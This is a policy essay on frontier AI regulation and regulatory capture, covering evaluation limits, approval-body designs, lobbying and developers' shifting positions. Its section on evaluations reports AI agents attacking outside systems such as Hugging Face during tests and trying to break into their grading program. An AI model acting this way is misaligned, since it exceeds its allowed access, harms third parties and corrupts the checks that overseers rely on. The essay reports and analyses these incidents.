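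Tests are also poor at detecting harms that depend on how people use a model. For *Under the Radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed research and interviewed 16 experts, some of whom worked for AI companies. It concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot establish by themselves that a model is safe. Laboratory tests may be a poor guide to how a system affects real people, and developers can improve scores by training on test questions or choosing favorable tests. Shevlane and colleagues had conceded similar limits in 2023.

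The problem is worse for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on someone's behalf. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, not whether it had made a serious mistake along the way. An agent recently sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which a test of whether a model can help make a weapon would not have caught.

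A more basic weakness is that a model can do damage before anyone releases it, as events in 2026 showed. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article drawing on an investigation by METR, says that the agents also tried to break into the program grading them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

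A check just before release would have come too late to prevent the July attacks. It might have made an attack more likely, because testing a model's ability to hack means giving it tools, a target and often a network connection. More testing increases this risk unless testers also get much better at containing models. And if agents can interfere with the program that grades them, a reassuring score may be wrong.

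In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for dealing with such incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notifying the government.

Shevlane and colleagues recommended checks before and during training as well as before release, but governments mostly adopted the checks before release. These are easier to arrange, because there is a finished product to examine, and less disruptive for developers, because nobody has to interrupt training. It is hard to tell which reason mattered more.

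### Designs that would give someone the power to refuse

Drug regulation is the usual model for a stronger system. Companies run and pay for their own trials, and since 1992 they have also paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, but the FDA judges the results and can still refuse to approve a drug.

Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and Carson Ezell examined whether FDA-style approval could work for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They found that it fits AI poorly in several ways. A drug is a fixed substance, but developers keep updating a model, and other companies build it into new products. Drug trials measure known outcomes such as survival, whereas nobody has a full list of the harms an advanced model might cause. AI can also harm people who never used the product, and many companies may contribute to a single harm.

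They didn't reject approval altogether, and thought better tests and experience with other rules could solve some of these problems. Their objections therefore support building up testing first. The objections are a weaker argument for leaving the final decision with developers indefinitely, because uncertainty about a model's dangers is also a reason for someone other than its seller to judge them.

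One developer has asked for something close to this. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would have to test models above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three.

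Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving governments the power to block models, but neither Britain nor the United States has taken it. If officials had simply absorbed his views, they would be regulating Anthropic more strictly. But he also wanted the law to limit this power to those four risks. Under his plan, a government could block a model that helps people make weapons, but not one that gives them dangerous medical advice. The limit makes political abuse less likely, and it also keeps his proposal within the frontier framing.

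Aviation also shows that a regulator's formal power to refuse approval may not be enough, because the regulator can still depend on the manufacturer's account of the risks. The Federal Aviation Administration had the authority to reject Boeing's 737 MAX, but it relied on Boeing employees for much of the safety work before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body based instead on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

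Hassabis would rely mostly on industry money because the body would need to pay for scarce experts and a great deal of computing. CAISI's $10 million budget suggests he has a point. But developers could influence a body that depends on them for income and, at first, consults them about its tests. Hassabis would reduce the second kind of influence by having the body eventually write its own secret tests.

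He also wrote that designation as a "Frontier Lab" would carry "significant prestige", which was meant to attract companies to the scheme. But Kwak's theory suggests that regulators tend to defer to high-status industries, so a regulator that grants this status could become more deferential to the companies that receive it.

The two proposals differ mainly over who makes the final decision on a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Amodei's federal agency, which could block releases from its first day, with Hassabis's industry-funded body, which would start with voluntary tests.

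In September Amodei added a proposal to address the problem of timing. Each developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could check training as well as finished models and report incidents. Anthropic unilaterally committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such evaluators might notice a badly contained test before it went wrong. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan, they would verify and report, but the developer would still decide what to do.

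Outsiders can learn a lot this way, but a separate review of Anthropic shows that little of it may reach the public. METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions but that the company "redacted a lot" of the report. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

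That second reason is plausible, and McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a passage quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said that the redacted material included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Officials who read only the public version would have to take those conclusions largely on trust. A government could solve this by requiring companies to give it the full report in confidence.

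| Design | Who writes the test | Who pays | Who can refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|
| British testing | AISI | Taxpayers | The developer |
| American voluntary testing | CAISSI and its partners; the NSA for the classified cyber test | Taxpayers, with some work by private partners | The developer |
| EU AI Act | The developer, or the Commission and its experts if they step in | The developer for its own tests, the Commission for its own | The developer at first; the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model |
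| Drug-style approval | The company designs trials to the regulator's standards | The company, including fees to the regulator | The regulator |
| Amodei's aviation-style regulation, June 2026 | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | Not specified in his essay | The government, for four kinds of risk |
| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | The body, consulting developers at first | Mostly industry | The developer at first; later a model must pass the body's tests |
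| Amodei's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | No single test; evaluators check the developer's practices and models | Not specified in press accounts | The developer |

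## Do the channels of cultural capture run between developers and officials?

Officials who test frontier models need to know how developers build them, and the quickest way to learn is to hire people who have done it. Governments have also accepted staff paid by outside funders, and have invited developers to summits and private meetings. These contacts could allow developers to influence officials through all three channels that Kwak described (identity, status and relationships). Although the contacts are easy to document, it is much harder to find a decision that they changed.

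### Identity and the movement of staff

Britain's AI Security Institute recruited several senior people from developers. Jade Leung, one of the three leading writers of *Frontier AI Regulation*, left OpenAI for the British government and became the institute's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led a safety research team at Google DeepMind. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute. His nonprofit had originated the safety framework.

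Leung and Christiano had helped to develop the frontier approach before they took office, so Kwak's theory isn't needed to explain their views. It is more useful to ask why governments chose them. In 2023 most people who could test a model for dangerous abilities worked at a few companies and nonprofits, so a government that hired for that skill would usually hire someone who held those views too.

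Ministers may sometimes have appointed people for their existing views on frontier risk. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired Britain's taskforce, had warned about a race to "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* in April 2023, two months before his appointment. Developers therefore did not need to win him over through friendship or prestige once he was in the job.

Officials who used to work for a developer aren't necessarily still loyal to it. In the Dutch survey of financial supervisors, experience in finance was only weakly linked to identifying with the sector. Former employees may also know better than anyone where a company's safety claims are weak.

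NIST, the American institute's parent agency, also seems to have had its own professional identity. VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported in March 2024 that some staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They worried that his links to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk, would compromise the agency's objectivity. If the report was right, some officials resisted the newcomers' outlook instead of absorbing it.

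Officials have also gone to work for developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Two other interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister known as a critic of the technology industry. He joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

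The hope of such a job could influence an official, but that would be material capture. We can infer little from the moves about what these people believed while in office. O's case also counts against the view that the revolving door spread the frontier framing, because he used his experience of government to oppose rules on general-purpose models.

The best available count is in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which reports ten high-profile revolving-door cases in 100 news articles: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, all American or British, the official held a stake in a company while in public office. The count covers only cases that journalists thought worth reporting. Nobody can calculate a rate from it, or say whether such cases are more common in AI than in banking, without knowing how many officials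 never worked for a developer.

None of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought bank regulators did with banks. When the experts mentioned group identity, they mostly meant lobbyists appealing to a politician's party or, in Europe, to national pride in a local company. This is the most direct evidence on the identity channel, and it is negative. But the interviews took place in January and February 2024, when Britain's institute was about three months old and Christiano had not yet been appointed to the American one. The experts could hardly have known how staff at either institute would come to see themselves.

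### Fellowships and their funders

The US Congress has few technical specialists, and outside organisations pay for some of them. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was helping to fund fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. That December it reported that technology companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association.

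The foundation had close personal ties to one developer, though it had no AI model to sell, which seems to put its fellows outside any theory of industry capture. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025. Kwak had this sort of relationship in mind, except that here it links a developer to a funder. A fellow in a Senate office is a step further away and may never have met Karnofsky or Amodei.

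A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that additional technical expertise, which company-funded fellows provide, sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. This is one of the few claims about how such staff affect an office. The effect would suit the companies, but the reason may be that an engineer notices when a strict rule would not work. To tell whether the funding matters, a researcher would have to compare the advice of company-funded fellows with that of equally qualified staff on the public payroll.

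### Summits, forums and private meetings

About 100 people attended the Bletchley Park summit, all by invitation. Just before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter objecting that the event was closed and excluded the people most affected by AI. The guests did include groups not allied with the industry, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The objection applies more strongly to the agenda, which the government set before anyone arrived.

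Schumer's first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting with senators in September 2023, is a more suspicious case. According to one interviewee, Microsoft, which had hired Schumer's aide, was the only company with two representatives there. But they were Bill Gates and Satya Nadella, whom a Senate leader might well have invited anyway. The forums ended in a 2024 policy roadmap that recommended large sums for AI research and left legislation to the committees, so if the aim was a frontier licensing law, the access did not achieve it.

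Broader counts show that industry had more access than anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite research finding that industry organisations hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. An interviewee told them that 77 percent of the AI meetings registered by senior members of the European Commission that year were with industry. The European figure is a little below the share that Gary Gensler reported for large institutions at his derivatives agency.

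Meeting counts don't show what the companies asked for or whether they got it. In Europe, companies with all this access fought duties on general-purpose models, and the AI Act imposed such duties anyway. Lobbying may have weakened them, but if officials had simply adopted the views of the people they met most, the Act would probably not include the category of systemic risk.

Personal relationships may matter more than the number of meetings. One interviewee thought an executive at a major AI company had more influence in policy debates partly because they were sociable and knew many people. Another pointed out that AI auditors speak at the same events as the companies they may have to assess. Both observations are plausible, and Kwak would have predicted them, but neither interviewee connected a friendship to a particular rule.

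### Status

When Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run an agency that enforced the rules he was recommending. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to suggest other candidates. A senator would probably not ask the head of a tobacco company the same thing. The evening before the hearing, Altman had dined with about 60 members of the House. That November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak ended the Bletchley summit by interviewing Elon Musk on stage.

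These episodes are good evidence of deference but much weaker evidence of influence, because Congress never created the agency Altman recommended. Britain did build a testing institute, but it had announced its taskforce months before Sunak interviewed Musk.

Experts in seven of the 17 interviews raised concerns about status. One said elected officials may echo an executive because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said companies present engineers as the only people who really understand AI and dismiss outside experts as old and out of date.

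Unlike Altman, the executives who used this second tactic opposed regulation, and they said that people who build AI are not afraid of it. Prestige in AI therefore lends weight to both sides. A senator who deferred to famous technologists in 2023 could have come away convinced that AI might end civilisation or that such fears were silly, depending on whom the senator met. Status could help explain why officials listened to technologists at all, but explaining why some governments adopted the frontier framing also requires knowing which technologists they found impressive.

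### What 17 experts said about influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which ways were most relevant to AI.

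| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies drawing attention to some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies funding university research or controlling the computing it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withholding details of models and training data |
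| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to prominent executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who share its views |
| Group identity | 3 to 6 | Appeals to party or country |
| Relationships | 3 to 6 | Personal contacts of executives and lobbyists |

Cultural capture ranks well down this list. The experts more often cited agenda-setting and advocacy, which can work without friendship or shared identity. But agenda-setting is close to framing as Entman defined it, so the study is stronger evidence that developers shaped how officials saw the problem than that they did so through Kwak's channels.

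The sample was small and not random, and the printed list probably prompted some answers. The figures show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Friendship and group loyalty may also score low because they are the hardest forms of influence for an outsider to see.

The study is also connected to the network of researchers who helped develop frontier regulation. Its first author worked at RAND, whose head had called for licensing large models, and Markus Anderljung gave feedback, according to the acknowledgements. These ties are no reason to doubt the results, which are unflattering to the industry, but they illustrate how hard it is to find an AI policy expert wholly outside the network.

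Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time, though many were concerned about the level of industry influence.

### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues are much less cautious, and urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. About half the articles also contained a narrative that could justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15).

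A summary by Birhane and colleagues describes all 100 articles as published around four policy events: the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. According to the paper itself, this was true of only 75, all from Reuters. The other 25 came from a larger set that researchers had chosen for its focus on regulation and capture and had shared in a private discussion forum.

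Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, and revolving-door cases appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, although Reuters may simply leave lobbying out of most of its stories. Even the 75 Reuters articles were not a random sample of AI news, because the researchers used titles to select articles about regulation.

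The coding was also difficult. Two trained readers who had helped to develop the categories coded each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and entirely different ones for 35. They then settled their differences through discussion, which is a legitimate method, but with so much initial disagreement, the total of 249 depends heavily on judgement.

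Some of the 27 mechanisms do not involve influencing regulators. One of the most common, ignoring existing law, covers companies accused of breaching copyright or privacy rules. A company that breaks the law may face a weak regulator, or just one that hasn't caught it yet. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs, which is hard to reconcile with calling it an emergency.

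### Pressure for weaker rules

Both studies mostly describe companies pushing for weak regulation or none. Most of the experts interviewed worried about rules that would be too weak, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors. The experts heard companies argue that regulation would let China win or stifle open-source software. Some said that companies wanted rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models, which is almost the reverse of the accusation that developers used frontier risk to distract governments from everyday harms.

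The news study fits that charge even less well. It groups the narratives it found into 11 families, none of them about catastrophic danger. Its list of mechanisms includes companies playing down risks, and the closest it comes to exaggerated risk is an entry for hype about what the technology can do. A critic who cites the study's 249 instances as proof that governments adopted the industry's fear of rogue AI is using evidence about a different, and in some ways opposite, campaign.

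The two can be reconciled, because a developer might talk about catastrophe and offer a voluntary safety framework to avoid stricter rules. One expert thought that documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had in effect set the agenda for regulation, and another suggested that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do. California's SB 53, which made an existing industry practice compulsory, would fit that account.

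But this turns the claim about frontier risk into a claim about how strict the rules are. It predicts that developers will support frontier rules while they are light and resist them once they become demanding. We can test that by looking at what each company lobbied for, but not by counting deregulatory slogans in the press.

### What reaches officials in writing

Most influence happens in private, but American agencies publish the comments they receive on possible rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match, using 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

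They found little sign of it. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues infer that businesses relied on their status and experience instead of outside evidence. If so, their comments would be a good place to look for the status channel, since officials would have to take companies at their word. A more mundane explanation is that a company describing its own product often has nothing to cite. The business category also includes firms of every kind, so these comments are weak evidence about frontier developers in particular.

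They also found that 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of the citations organisations made to their own work. These commenters were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An official could therefore read a long list of references that came from a small number of organisations, not all of them companies. The founding papers on frontier AI have a similar problem, because their authors overlapped.

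The study covers only what people submitted. It does not measure whether officials believed any of it, and a company with private access may not bother to put its best arguments in a public comment.

An experiment described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) comes closer to measuring how policymakers respond. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and a control version gave only background on the think tank. They then tracked who clicked on links to further material or signed up for a webinar.

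Expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28 percent over the control, and stories increased it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories worked just as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. Legislators seem open to vivid accounts of what AI might do, which could help a developer who warns of a rogue model, or equally a campaigner who describes a tenant refused a flat by an algorithm.

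The experiment predates the debate about frontier AI, and clicks show interest rather than agreement. But unlike the interviews and the news counts, it assigned policymakers different messages and compared their responses. The version that emphasized the sender's identity did worst. This is only weak evidence against a strong role for status, because the sender was a think tank, which has much less prestige than OpenAI.

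## Do AI companies agree on what should be regulated?

At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, two AI companies framed regulation differently. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for licences, focusing on the developers of the most capable models. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged Congress to adopt "precision regulation", by which IBM meant rules for deploying AI in particular uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses and none for the technology itself.

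### Who backs rules on uses

Montgomery did want companies using AI in high-risk areas to be required to assess its effects, including bias, and to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. That September, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, argued against licensing and said both the creators and deployers of AI should be accountable for it.

Meta took up the use-based framing in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, said governments should regulate applications and not the technology. He thought developers would stop developing the technology if the law made them liable for what other people built with it.

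The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz takes a similar view. In November 2024 its founders and the leaders of Microsoft jointly called for rules that focus on how people apply and misuse AI. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, has argued for regulating use instead of development, mostly by enforcing existing laws, such as those against fraud and discrimination. This is a lighter programme than IBM's, which would require a company that screens tenants to look for bias before anyone complained. Under Andreessen Horowitz's approach, the government would mostly act afterwards.

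Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all backed rules for frontier developers, but the two camps overlap. In June 2023 Google, which owns DeepMind, told the US Commerce Department that it preferred existing sector regulators to a "Department of AI", but the next month it helped launch the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models 18 months before its statement with Andreessen Horowitz. Meta signed the Seoul commitments.

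### Good arguments that also suit the companies

The best argument for regulating developers is that only they can examine a model's abilities and add safeguards before anyone else has it. A hospital or a bank cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model it rents.

This framing is also convenient for the largest developers. They already test their models and publish safety frameworks, so a law that requires these things would add little to their costs. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can also watch for misuse and cut off customers who misuse the models. A company that publishes its weights can do neither, so a strict duty to prevent misuse would hurt it more.

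OpenAI has tried to answer this objection. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that safety requirements should apply only to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and should not become a way of restricting open models. This is what the company wants, and a bill could still turn out differently.

The case for regulating uses is that harm depends heavily on what people do with a model. A rule against discriminatory hiring still applies when the technology changes, and officials who know the labour market can enforce it without predicting what the next model will be able to do.

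Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and IBM all favor regulating uses of AI rather than model development, and each would benefit from that approach. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, so rules on uses would place most duties on the people who downloaded them. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in start-ups that would have to pay for compliance if the law covered model development. IBM sells AI to businesses, which would carry many of the duties under rules on uses, and it sells software to help them comply.

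Commercial interest predicts fairly well which side a company takes, but Elon Musk supported SB 1047 even though his company xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover. An argument that serves a company's interests can also be correct.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who don't sell AI models, also support the use-based framing. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing the context in which people will use it.

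One of their examples is a phishing email. An attacker asks a model for a persuasive message to a company's staff, and a marketing manager asks for much the same thing. The two messages may look alike, because the attacker adds the dangerous link or attachment later. The model can't tell the requests apart. Its developer could make it refuse both, but then it couldn't help the marketing manager.

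Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters. They still favour probing models for dangerous abilities, preferably with outsiders in charge, but mainly to give early warning to whoever runs those defences.

The argument is strong when a model has access to only a small part of what someone is doing, as a chatbot did in 2024, but it is weaker for agents. A model that works through all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack has information about the reconnaissance, the break-in and the takeover. That information may not show whether the network's owner hired the attacker to test security, but the developer could check this before giving a customer access to the model's full hacking ability. This check happens outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but the developer has to carry it out.

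Defences outside the model work only once somebody has installed them, and many organisations are slow to fix known weaknesses. A developer can give defenders more time by delaying release or by giving them access first.

Both sides can cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke in during an evaluation, before there was any customer or application for a use-based rule to cover. But much of the failure was in how OpenAI had contained the agents, which is part of the system around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test can certify a model as safe in every setting, but that doesn't mean the law should leave developers unregulated.

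### A tenant and a hospital

Suppose a landlord buys a tool that scores rental applicants, and the tool rejects some of them because of their race, which American housing law forbids. Use-based rules apply to the landlord and the screening company. A regulator can demand their records, submit applications that differ only in the applicant's race, and order changes.

Frontier rules usually wouldn't apply to anyone in this case. The tool may be a simple statistical model, far below the compute threshold in California's SB 53. Even if it runs on a frontier model, an unlawful rejection falls far short of California's definition of a catastrophe.

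But use-based rules can also miss the developer of a general-purpose model. If hundreds of screening companies rely on the same biased model, a regulator who deals with them one at a time has to correct the same fault hundreds of times, while the developer could correct it once. A rule that applied only to landlords would not reach that developer. Krishna's version could, because it also holds creators accountable, and the EU's broad definition of systemic risk might too.

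Now suppose a stranger uses a general-purpose model to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records. Use-based rules apply to the stranger, whose attack is already a crime. But the police may never identify the attacker, who could be abroad and unable to pay for the damage. No one here is in the landlord's position, because the hospital did not deploy the model. The government can require hospitals to improve their security, which would help against attackers with or without AI. Under use-based rules, though, the developer would have no duty to notice or stop the attack.

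Frontier rules can require developers to act before an attack by testing a model's hacking ability, adding safeguards and watching for misuse. These duties help less if the attacker has downloaded an open model and trained it to stop refusing, because the developer has no control over that copy. They don't apply at all to models below the compute threshold.

Even this case only partly fits the frontier framing, because an attack on one hospital would probably be too small for SB 53 to cover. A developer could design its safeguards around much larger disasters, follow its published framework and have no duty to report the attack to the state. A legislator who cares about ordinary cyberattacks would need a lower threshold for harm than the one in the frontier laws, or better security rules for hospitals.

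### How positions changed

OpenAI has used both framings. In September 2022 it sent European officials a white paper on the draft AI Act, which *Time* published in June 2023. OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. This use-based argument would have put the Act's heaviest duties on OpenAI's customers. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to require licenses for developers.

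The two positions do not contradict each other, since GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman had in mind. But the European duties were in a draft law that might soon have applied to OpenAI, while the American licences were only an idea.

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and said that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China. That August, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. Under that proposal, OpenAI would have met its state duties through commitments it had already made.

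In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. It wanted Congress first to require the federal testing centre to evaluate the most capable models, and then to override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI also backed some use-based rules against everyday harms, including age checks and parental controls for teenagers and bans on certain deepfakes.

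The clearest reversal came on 9 September 2026, when Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements and said that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He also endorsed four California bills. OpenAI had lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

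That explanation is believable, because OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face eight weeks earlier. But the attack had also made regulation more likely, and a company that expects a law has good reason to help write it. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares publicly, which gave them another reason to look responsible. Lehane's statement fits all these motives. OpenAI's position on a bill that lets the government stop a release would be more informative, but Lehane endorsed no particular federal bill in September.

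Anthropic has been more consistent about whom to regulate than how strictly. It sought amendments to weaken SB 1047 before giving it qualified support, and endorsed the milder SB 53. In June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models, and Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. By October the company was showing congressional offices a draft bill that would override some state laws, including California's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

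Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model. This angered people who wanted stricter rules. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi called the enforcement provisions weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, and accused Anthropic's policy team of protecting the business at the expense of safety.

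Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi quotes, offered a more sympathetic explanation. He also thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

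Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then promised to revise the section on state laws, in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. On 30 November, Amodei asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits the suspicion that developers support frontier rules only while those rules are light, and Anthropic's draft bill partly fits it. Amodei's public proposals don't fit it, because they would give the government more power over Anthropic than any current American law does.

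### David Sacks's accusation

In 2026 the most prominent person accusing frontier developers of regulatory capture was David Sacks, a venture capitalist. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and then helped lead the president's council of science advisers. He first made the charge as czar in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

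By August 2026 Sacks was attacking both Amodei's and Hassabis's plans for testing models before release. He called them a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win.

David Sacks made his fullest statement in a post on X on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces it at length. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission if their models frightened them. If they insisted on their preferred regulations first, he wrote, it would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

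He was right that a company can slow down on its own. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But a developer that pauses alone may lose ground to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei wanted coordination. Sacks answered that an antitrust exemption would let the two companies "form a cartel". The objection is serious because competitors who agree to hold back their products can also use the agreement to protect their profits.

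Sacks also accused them of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Anthropic's October and November proposals don't support this, although they came after his accusation. Cimino said the October draft preserved state common law on liability, and InfoCom reports that under Amodei's November proposals, companies would remain liable even if they complied with the new rules.

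His claim that METR was not independent, because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", has some basis in the close ties among the people who developed the frontier approach. Those ties are a reason for other evaluators to check METR's work, but they don't show that its findings are wrong.

In a column for Townhall, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson made Stigler's argument about compliance costs, using audits as his example. The economic point is sound. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, but we can infer little about Anthropic from that because a chatbot will readily build a case from the material its user gives it.

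A law's effect depends on which companies it covers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that on 17 October David Sacks objected to the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in Anthropic's draft bill, saying it would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

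A rough calculation suggests that he had a point but exaggerated it. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but most start-ups don't train large models from scratch. The law would affect more of them if it also counted the computation used to train an open model they had adapted. More companies will also cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

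Sacks thought Anthropic's draft covered too many companies, while its safety critics thought it did too little to stop a dangerous model. Both could be right, and a law with wide coverage and weak powers to block a release would suit a large developer. But the EU uses the same threshold, and someone who expects dangerous abilities to become cheaper to develop would also naturally choose a low threshold.

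### The accusers' interests

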